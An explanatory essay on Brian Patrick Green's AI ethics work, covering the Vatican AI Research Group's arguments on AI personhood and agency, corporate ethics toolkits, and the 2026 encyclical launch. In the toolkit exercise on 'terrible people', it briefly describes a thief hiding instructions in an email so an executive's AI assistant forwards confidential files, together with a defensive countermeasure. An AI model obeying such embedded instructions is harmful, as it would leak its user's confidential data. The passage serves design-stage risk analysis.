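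An encounter needs two persons, so the group asks what a person is. It models personhood on the Trinity, the Christian doctrine of one God in three persons, and describes God's inner life as "loving mutual self-gift". Human beings, made in God's image, are persons who can give themselves to others. The group holds that this requires consciousness, a subjective grasp of reality that AI lacks, and concludes that an AI cannot be a friend. Naoise Grenham, in CEME's *'Encountering Artificial Intelligence' edited by Gaudet et al*, gives another of the group's reasons, that friends are vulnerable to each other and a machine is not. The group also warns that people who leave caring to machines may become worse at it.

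In *Vatican research group's book outlines AI's 'brave new world'*, Prusak thinks it may be a mistake to start the argument with consciousness. If robots one day behave exactly as people do, anyone who still denies that they are conscious seems to need a reason for believing that other people are. Prusak would rather start with friendship and show that machines do not provide it. He also objects to a passage in which the group allows that God could make a machine conscious, as if consciousness could be dropped into a puppet like Pinocchio.

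Prusak's suggestion has the practical advantage of relying on a difference that people can notice without a theory of consciousness. A friend who sits up all night with someone gives up sleep and the chance to be elsewhere, while a chatbot that talks to millions of people at once gives up nothing for any of them. But whether a machine could ever make a real sacrifice depends on whether anything matters to it, which eventually raises the question of consciousness again.

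### Why the group denies that AI has true agency

Scherz and Green edited the second book, published in December 2025, and were its lead authors, with eleven contributors. Green told Straus that its central question is whether humans will still make choices or AI will make them all.

Computer scientists call a program an agent if it acts on its own to achieve good outcomes. The group defines responsible agency more narrowly, as voluntary action that a person freely chooses, for reasons, in pursuit of human goods. In chapter 4, Scherz, Green and their co-authors argue that AI lacks responsible agency, for two main reasons.

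The group argues that AI systems choose the means to ends that people set, whereas humans can also deliberate about ends, as they do when they adopt a child or go on hunger strike. It adds that an AI cannot refuse a task it has been programmed to perform, but chatbots refuse requests every day. Replying that developers trained them to refuse does not settle much, because parents and teachers train people too, and the group devotes a chapter to how others shape human agency.

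The other reason is that AI has no inner life and so "knows not what it does". The group cites the philosopher John Searle's story of a person who sits in a sealed room and answers questions in Chinese by consulting a huge reference book. People outside would think that someone in the room understood Chinese, but the person inside does not. The group's argument depends mostly on this reason, but many functionalists, who define the mind by what it does, reply that the person and the book together might understand. The group explains why functionalists and materialists tend to see agents in machines, but the chapter gives them little reason to change their minds.

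It also relies on the claim that language models have no obvious way to make logical inferences. That claim is now hard to defend, because these models now prove theorems that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove. Their success doesn't undermine the argument about inner life, because a machine could be very good at mathematics and still experience nothing.

The group denies that AI is conscious, whereas Green called himself agnostic on the question in 2018. The group sometimes limits this denial to AI "in any foreseeable form", and a joint text can't show whether Green himself still has doubts.

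The book departs from his earlier article more clearly on efficiency. In 2018 he wrote that people should want to be "efficient at good". The group argues that human goods are too varied to measure on one scale, and that someone who tries to save time on love has misunderstood it. Both views can be right in different cases, since a charity should deliver vaccines efficiently but nobody should try to be efficient when visiting a dying friend.

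### Which skills to keep

Chapter 6 is more discriminating about deskilling than the 2018 article. People lose skills whenever technology changes, and often they are better off. Plato had Socrates complain that writing would weaken the mind, and hardly anyone now wishes that people had never learned to write. The group therefore sorts tasks by how much caution they need:

- People can automate simple, repetitive work, such as tightening bolts on an assembly line, with little worry, provided the workers can find other jobs.
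- They should be very careful with skills that train the mind, such as mental arithmetic.
- They should never completely hand over work that calls for judgment, creativity, empathy or practical wisdom, which includes most crafts and professions.

"Never completely" is a weak safeguard because people can lose skill even while they stay involved. The Polish doctors still held the instrument and made every decision, yet their unaided detection rate fell. The group has a better model in airline pilots, who leave the dull cruising phase to the autopilot and usually take off and land themselves. Hospitals could likewise have doctors do some examinations without AI.

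The group also argues that people can fall behind as the world becomes more complicated, even if they keep their skills, a point missing from Green's earlier warning. No team could look through all the satellite images that track changes to the Earth's surface, so an AI that picks out what deserves attention makes people more capable.

In the book's introduction, however, the group says it will study threats that AI imposes on people from outside, and leave for another time the ways people choose to give up agency. This is an odd limit, because much of the deskilling that worried Green in 2018 is the kind people choose. The book keeps returning to chosen losses of agency anyway, for instance with the student who asks a chatbot to write an essay.

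Chapter 8 considers a more distant future and strengthens Green's earlier comparison with parents. The group likens people who let AI decide everything to the infants of neglectful parents, since a machine cannot care for them and its developers cannot love them. The group also considers brain implants, including one researchers have worked on that detects the urge to binge on food and stops it. The patient might be freer without the urge, but the group asks whether the patient or the device has overcome it, and what would happen if someone used such an implant to silence a nagging conscience.

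### Rules, design and ownership

In chapter 10 the group calls for legal remedies that would let people know when they are dealing with AI and appeal against its decisions, which would have helped the prisoner in Louisiana. It also offers questions for telling persuasion from manipulation. An advertisement is probably manipulative if the target does not know anyone is trying to persuade him, or if it works only when he is angry or afraid.

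In Chapter 11, the group says machines should be designed to support skilled work instead of replacing it, and should not pretend to be human. It praises AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and leaves the biology to biologists, and software that writes up a medical appointment while the doctor attends to the patient. The group sees no particular human excellence in filling out a chart. But some doctors may think a case through by writing the notes, and the group argues in the same chapter that students learn a subject by writing about it.

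The group's case against self-driving cars is weaker still. The group argues that driving teaches patience, courtesy and care for pedestrians because drivers can do serious harm. That is true, but people can learn patience in a queue or from their own children, without putting strangers at risk. If self-driving cars prevented many deaths, the lost moral training would be a poor reason to keep people driving.

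Chapter 11 also goes beyond Green's 2018 ideas about money. The group worries that a basic income could leave people dependent and feeling useless, so it would rather spread ownership. One hypothetical scheme would give everyone AI company shares that they could not sell. The group cites Mondragón, a Spanish federation of 81 cooperatives with 70,000 employees, as evidence that large firms can work differently. It does not endorse any particular policy.

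### Chatbots and God

The same reasoning applies to chatbots that answer religious questions or offer spiritual advice. In 2018, Green noted that people might come to trust AI as believers trust God, without understanding what it is doing. Bishop Robert Barron had compared providence to the navigation app Waze, whose strange routes often turn out for the best. Green replied that Waze also makes very bad recommendations and is "not the god of travel and traffic". A chatbot that speaks confidently about God invites the same misplaced trust on a more serious matter.

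According to CEME's summary of its first book, the group gives AI only a minor, assisting role in spiritual life and warns against treating it as an all-knowing source of truth. In its second book, the group says that handing over our agency to something we made is a kind of idolatry, but it welcomes apps that introduce people to new prayers.

Green's comments about chatbots in general fit this view. He told Straus that a bot should always identify itself as one, because AI will at some point be "superhumanly manipulative". He also wants users to ask whether the bot is making them better people. On the Comment podcast he described the Eucharist, the rite in which Catholics receive bread and wine as the body and blood of Christ, as God's continuing physical presence in the world. Software can explain that belief, but it cannot be present at the altar or beside a hospital bed. By Green's argument,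 a priest who let software write all his letters to the bereaved might also become worse at consoling them.

A lonely person with no priest or friend to call is a harder case. In 2018, Green thought AI might relieve loneliness, though he called this speculation. He also feared that AI could make loneliness worse by crowding out deeper relationships. He wrote that if AI does help, it should then "get out of the way".

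## How Green puts ethics into practice in companies, teaching and the Church

Green fears that people will lose their moral judgment for lack of practice, and much of his own work gives engineers and managers that practice. In 2018 he, Shannon Vallor and Irina Raicu, who directs the Markkula Center's internet ethics programme, produced training materials called Ethics in Technology Practice. In *A Practical New Resource for Tech Ethics*, they offered the materials to companies under growing public pressure to take more care. The Omidyar Network, a philanthropic investment firm, paid for the project. The materials listed in its *Ethics in Tech* are a workshop guide, introductions to ethical theory, case studies, a toolkit, a sample workflow and a list of best practices.

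### Seven exercises and an AI assistant

The toolkit contains seven exercises for design teams. In *Ethical Toolkit*, which she signed alone, Vallor compares the search for ethical risks to penetration testing, in which a company has people attack its own computers to find weaknesses. Finding none is good news, but the company keeps testing.

Vallor illustrates each exercise with a different invented company. Company D is designing an AI assistant for executives who want to rely less on human assistants. She uses this example only for the fourth exercise, but a team could apply all seven to it roughly as follows.

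1. Ethical risk sweeping. At a compulsory meeting, every member of the team names some ways the assistant could hurt people. It might leak a planned merger or put secretaries out of work. The team repeats the exercise at the prototype stage, in beta testing and after release, because it has probably missed something.
2. Pre-mortem. The team imagines that the product has already ended in disaster and works out how small failures combined. Suppose engineers let the assistant guess email addresses, salespeople told customers that nobody needed to check its messages, and an executive stopped reading them. The assistant then sends the merger plan to a rival.
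3. Expanding the ethical circle. The designers consult people whose interests they have only assumed. These include secretaries, and also everyone who writes to the executive, since none of them agreed to let a machine read their messages.
4. Case-based analysis. The team studies four earlier assistants, of which two succeeded, one failed on the market and one never reached it. All four raised worries about privacy, and executives handle unusually sensitive data. The public had also objected to assistants with female personas, which would be more awkward here because of the old stereotype of the female secretary.
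5. Remembering the benefits. The team asks whether society will really be better off with the assistant, and what the company would sacrifice to build it properly.
6. Thinking about "the terrible people". A thief could hide instructions in an email, hoping that the assistant will obey them and forward confidential files. The designers could make it ask the executive before it sends anything outside the company.
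7. Closing the loop. The company gives outsiders a way to report harm and makes a particular manager responsible for acting on what they report.

Vallor, Green and Raicu (2018) show in *Sample Design Workflow* where such exercises could fit into an ordinary design process, and they tell teams to adapt the plan to their own product.

These exercises would probably turn up problems that a hurried team would miss. They are less helpful for deciding which problems should stop a project. Vallor mentions "no-go" risks without saying what makes a risk a no-go, so Company D could write down that its product will replace secretaries and then sell it anyway. Her invented companies tend to behave well. One shelves its design for a tracking device for children's shirt collars after realising that predators and jealous spouses could use it, but a real company that had already spent millions might find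 a reason to continue.

Vallor also wants repetition to strengthen people's ability to notice ethical problems, so the exercises are a small remedy for moral deskilling as long as people do them themselves. A team that asked a chatbot to write its list of risks might get a good list, but its members would not get practice at noticing risks.

### Six ways of looking at a decision

For the choice itself, the Center has an older and more general tool. The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *A Framework for Ethical Decision Making* takes the user through five steps: identify the ethical issue, get the facts, evaluate the options, choose one and test it, then act and reflect on the outcome. The user evaluates the options through six "lenses", which would raise different questions about Company D's assistant:

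- Rights: does it respect the privacy of people who write to the executive?
- Justice: do secretaries pay for a convenience that executives enjoy?
- Utilitarian: does the time it saves outweigh the lost jobs and the leaks?
- Common good: what happens to trust in business if nobody knows who wrote a letter?
- Virtue: will an executive who never writes his own apologies get worse at apologising?
- Care: what does the company owe the particular secretary who has worked there for twenty years?

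The answers may conflict. Kwan, McLean and Raicu write in *Introduction to “A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making”* that there is no ethics algorithm and that users must balance the considerations themselves. Anyone who believes in prudence should agree, but this freedom also lets a company choose whatever it already wanted to do. The framework offers a modest check by having users ask what someone they respect, or a public audience, would say about the choice.

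Green's colleagues deserve the credit for this tool. The Center does not list him among the ten main contributors to the current version, from November 2021. *A Framework for Ethical Decision Making* (Velasquez, Moberg and colleagues, 2009) presents an earlier version that was in use before he arrived.

### A roadmap for a whole company

A design team can make Company D's assistant safer, but it usually cannot decide whether the company should sell one. Green's next project was a handbook for the executives who can, *Ethics in the Age of Disruptive Technologies* (Flahaux, Green and Skeet, 2023). *An Overview of the Five Stages of the ITEC Roadmap* (Flahaux, Green and Skeet, 2023) summarises the handbook's plan. ITEC is the Center's Institute for Technology, Ethics and Culture.

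| Stage | Who leads it | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Commit | Chief executive, or an ethics "champion" with the chief executive's full support | Adopts a basic principle and an ethics policy, and appoints the champion |
| 2. Assess | Champion | Finds out how it handles ethics now, through surveys and interviews |
| 3. Define | Champion | Sets the rules and responsibilities it will work by |
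| 4a. Change the culture | Head of human resources | Trains employees and gives them the power to act |
| 4b. Change the products | Head of product development | Builds ethical reviews into each product's life, from design to use |
| 5. Maintain | Champion | Measures performance, reviews the system every year and improves it |

The basic principle is "Our actions are for the common good of humanity and the environment." Flahaux and colleagues recommend that outsiders sometimes conduct the second-stage interviews and make the answers anonymous, since employees may not tell their bosses the truth. They warn that a half-hearted effort can drive away staff and customers, but think making no effort is worse.

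The handbook came out of a collaboration with the Vatican's Centre for Digital Culture. Paul Tighe, the Irish bishop who led the Vatican's early enquiries into AI, calls the cooperation "somewhat unlikely" in an introductory note. He writes that it respects the different beliefs of people in the industry and appeals to values most of them share, such as fairness, privacy and safety. A company can therefore use the handbook without believing that humans are made in God's image. This approach also makes the handbook vague, because people disagree about what the common good requires.

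### Do the tools change products?

Green has also studied how large companies run their ethics programmes, through the World Economic Forum. Its 2020 report *Ethics by Design* uses a scheme by Nicholas Epley and David Tannenbaum, who treat ethical behaviour as something an organisation can design for. Employees have to notice ethics (attention), see that a decision is an ethical one (construal) and want to act on it (motivation). The companies found construal hardest, and many had tools that were "nascent and underdeveloped". The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Collaboration with the World Economic Forum and Deloitte Encourages Ethical Use* credits Skeet as a major contributor to the report and does not mention Green.

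Green had a larger part in three company studies that followed, on Microsoft, IBM and Salesforce, a business software company. His profile at the Markkula Center describes him as a lead contributor to them. The Salesforce study, the World Economic Forum's *Responsible Use of Technology* (2022), says in its introduction that each company changed after "a stumble". Microsoft's was Tay, a chatbot it released on Twitter in 2016 and withdrew within 24 hours after pranksters taught it to make racist remarks. In 2018, Salesforce employees wrote an open letter objecting to the company's contract with US Customs and Border Protection while the government was separating migrant families. Marc Benioff, the chief executive, responded by creating an Office of Ethical and Humane Use. Its council, which includes outside experts and ordinary employees, only advises the chief executives, who make the final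 decisions.

Green and Lim (2021), in *4 Lessons on Designing Responsible, Ethical Tech*, write that Microsoft's efforts already showed in three products, including Custom Neural Voice, which generates synthetic speech. A Microsoft leader told the Forum's researchers that staff assessing the possible harms of such voices had interviewed voice actors, and that the company then restricted how customers could use and customise the technology. This account of an ethics review changing a product is believable, but it comes from Microsoft, and the assessment was the company's own, not one of the Center's seven exercises.

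Green and Lim also compared Microsoft with the best practices the Center published in 2018 and found that the company had adopted or begun to adopt most of them. This does not show that the list had any influence, because Microsoft may have learned the practices elsewhere.

The researchers were also close to the companies they described. By its own account, Salesforce helped to start the Forum project that later studied it. *3 lessons in tech ethics from a tech giant* (Green, Ratté and colleagues, 2022) summarised the Salesforce study for the public, and two of Green's three co-authors worked for Salesforce. Such closeness gives researchers access to people and documents but makes harsh conclusions less likely.

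None of these accounts compares similar products made with and without the tools, or counts the harms from one company's products before and after it adopted the tools. So it is quite possible that conscientious companies both adopt ethics programmes and make safer products, and that the programmes add little.

Outside pressure may also lead companies to act ethically. *Ethics by Design* cites decisions by IBM, Amazon and Microsoft not to sell facial recognition to police as examples of companies giving up business for ethical reasons. But it also says that Amazon sold its software to government agencies despite having access to research suggesting racial and gender bias, and barred police from using it only after a public outcry.

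At the Council on Foreign Relations webinar in 2026, Green said that companies' willingness to listen is "highly variable" and depends on their employees and culture. Some encourage staff to raise problems before a product is released, and some actively suppress ethical thinking. He said the decision often "just comes down to the bottom line", and that start-ups tend to rush because they have to survive from quarter to quarter.

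This is hard to reconcile with the handbook, in which Flahaux and colleagues write that "even mere self-interest should be sufficient motivation". Sometimes it is, because scandals are expensive. But Company D makes its money by replacing secretaries, and treating them better would not obviously be profitable. The companies that suppress ethical thinking are also the least likely to complete the first stage of the roadmap. In 2019 Green told Camosy that corporations unable to do the right thing by themselves should be forced to, by economic or political means. He still hoped self-regulation could work, but feared that the worst companies would ruin it for the rest.

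### Teaching engineers

Green also teaches AI ethics and space ethics to graduate engineers at Santa Clara. He told *Voices of Santa Clara*, in the student newspaper *The Santa Clara*, that ethics is "the most practical skill" because it concerns making decisions. By 2019 his AI course covered sixteen topics, including safety, bias, environmental damage, addiction and spiritual effects.

He said at the webinar that engineers who graduated decades ago often remember their ethics or religious studies class better than thermodynamics. But they can remember the class and still do what their boss wants. Ahmed Amer, a computer scientist at Santa Clara, raised this problem at a campus panel when he asked what good a broad education does if engineers then go to work under "perverse incentives" (Calande, 2026, *Are we building Babel or Jerusalem?*). Green's teaching and his handbook are therefore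 both necessary, since an engineer who spots a danger also needs a manager who will listen.

### The Vatican and Silicon Valley

Green met Bishop Tighe in April 2019, when Chinese and Western scholars gathered at Santa Clara to discuss AI. In *The Vatican and Artificial Intelligence*, an interview with Tighe, Green (2022) describes their two main projects. One brought together scholars from Catholic universities, some of whom formed the AI Research Group. The other gathered Catholic leaders in technology who wanted to help people develop and use AI ethically.

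Tighe told Green in an interview that the Vatican probably first took AI seriously because of the Minerva Dialogues, small meetings between Church officials and people from Silicon Valley that had begun about six years earlier. Eric Salobir, a Dominican priest, helped connect the two sides. Green has taken part in the dialogues. European business leaders also approached Pope Francis about AI.

In September 2019, Green attended a Vatican conference called "The Common Good in the Digital Age" and a smaller meeting beforehand. He told the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics that Pope Francis's address to the conference showed how serious the Vatican was. Green expected AI to disrupt civilisation as the Industrial Revolution had, and thought somebody had to take the lead in steering it.

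Green told Camosy that scandals had deservedly damaged the Church's reputation, but that the world had so few moral authorities left that people might still listen to it. The Church could question whether a technology was right, he said, but change beyond that would take millions of people, billions of dollars and years of work.

Tighe said in December 2021 that the Vatican might begin to outline a statement on AI, but that he did not mean an encyclical. In January 2025 two Vatican departments published *Antiqua et Nova*, a long note on AI and human intelligence. At the webinar, the bioethicist Michael Baggot drew from it the idea that AI is a product of human intelligence and an extension of our creativity, more than an artificial version of our minds. Green said later in the discussion that language models operate in an alien way. The two views are compatible, because people can make things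 they do not understand.

### Babel, Jerusalem and just war

Pope Leo XIV released *Magnifica Humanitas*, his encyclical on AI, on 25 May 2026. Green and four colleagues read all of it and held the Santa Clara panel 39 hours after its release. Green explained Leo's contrast between two biblical cities, Babel and Jerusalem. In Green's reading, Babel is a uniform world in which technology exploits or enslaves everyone in the same way, while Jerusalem is a city of many voices that people build together, each with a part to play. He connected Babel with the race to build machines as capable as people, which raises the question of what everyone else is for. He said Leo's answer is that technology should help people, not replace them.

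Green puts more weight on variety than Leo does in the passage where Leo introduces the two cities. In that passage, which Cootsona quotes in *An Encyclical Made for Us?*, Leo contrasts a power that claims to dominate the heavens with people who work together in God's presence to rebuild walls. Cootsona, a Protestant and a friend of Green's, would rather contrast Babel with Pentecost, the biblical story in which people hear one message in their own languages. Pentecost fits Green's point about many voices better than the image of a wall does.

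Cootsona also describes a disagreement at a meeting in Santa Clara on 6 June. Green suggested that Leo was shifting the Church's position on just-war theory, which sets out when a war can be morally right and how soldiers may fight it. A few minutes after he left the podium, another Catholic scholar gently corrected him. Cootsona thought the two differed over how closely Catholics must keep to a pope's words. He does not name the scholar or give either side's reasons, so his account does not show who was right. Popes sometimes change Catholic social teaching significantly through such documents, according to Nicholas Hayes-Mota, another member of the May panel.

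### Anthropic at the launch

When Leo presented the encyclical, Christopher Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, sat beside him. In AI and Faith's *A Syllabus and A Lightning Rod*, the theologian John Slattery collects some of the angry reactions. Timnit Gebru, who once co-led Google's ethical AI team, wrote that the Vatican should have partnered with exploited data workers or with people fighting data centres over polluted water. She compared choosing Anthropic to discussing the harms of the painkiller OxyContin with the Sackler family, whose company sold it. The writer Brian Merchant said that Anthropic had "played the Pope", and noted that it announced a $65 billion funding round the same week.

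Green defended the choice in comments to the National Catholic Reporter, quoted in the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Why is AI Company Anthropic Helping Launch Pope Leo XIV's Encyclical?* He said Olah was "probably the right person" of all those the Church could have chosen from the industry, and that inviting him showed the Church was willing to talk across great divides.

According to The Trumpet's *Pope Leo Calls for Church-Tech Ethics Partnership*, an article hostile to the Catholic Church, Anthropic lists Green as an "external commenter" on the constitution for Claude, which sets out how the company wants its AI model to behave. The article also names Tighe and Brendan McGuire, a priest who used to be a Silicon Valley executive. Commenting on a document does not make someone an employee or an ally, and companies ought to consult their critics, but readers weighing this defence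 should know that Green was judging a company he had advised.

Olah may well have been the best choice from the industry, but his defence also doesn't answer Gebru's question of why the Vatican had honoured the industry and not the people it harms. As Baggot pointed out, Leo's encyclical does discuss those people, including the miners who extract minerals for computers and the workers who label violent and sexual material for AI companies. One of them could have spoken at the launch as well as Olah, which would have fitted Green's own picture of a city with many voices.

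Slattery thought that both the company and the Church might have gained. Olah's presence drew Silicon Valley's attention, which had some value, but it also gave Anthropic a kind of moral endorsement that it had done little in public to earn from its critics.

### Principles for lawmakers

Green thinks the Church should supply principles and leave most policy to others. At the webinar, a bishop asked what the pope should add to make lawmakers act. Green replied that the Church presents the ethical and theological side, and people who know a field in detail work out how to apply it. This division of work is sensible, since popes have no special knowledge of software, but it also means two governments could each claim to follow Leo while passing opposite laws.

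One of Green's own principles would leave the policymakers much to decide. In *A Catholic Vision for a Positive Future with Divine, Human, and Artificial Intelligence*, an essay for the Future of Life Institute, Green writes that designers should make AI respect freedom of speech and religion, with "constant awareness that objective moral truths do exist". Suppose a couple asks a chatbot about IVF, which the Church condemns and many other people consider a blessing. Even if both sides believe in objective moral truth, the designer still has to choose what the chatbot will tell the couple.

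People of different beliefs can more easily share Green's priorities for lawmakers. He wants them to protect children from AI that manipulates them, to keep schools working, and to defend truthful information against deepfakes and other deception. In 2019 he told Camosy that false information was the most urgent problem in AI ethics, because "lies kill the mind" and people who cannot agree on facts cannot cooperate.

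He also wants action on nuclear security, where a mistake might leave nobody able to correct it. He left the details to Erin Dumbacher, a nuclear security expert on the panel. She wants every nuclear power to affirm that only a human can decide to launch, and suggested that American presidents might have to consult congressional leaders before a first strike. Green did not answer another listener's question, about a proposed agreement between the United States and China to slow AI development and postpone superintelligence until 2040, because the moderator gave it to Dumbacher alone.

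Green puts human survival first, but in his answer he said little about nuclear war and more about children and schools. The subjects are connected, because children who let machines do their thinking at school would be poorly prepared to control nuclear weapons or AI as adults.
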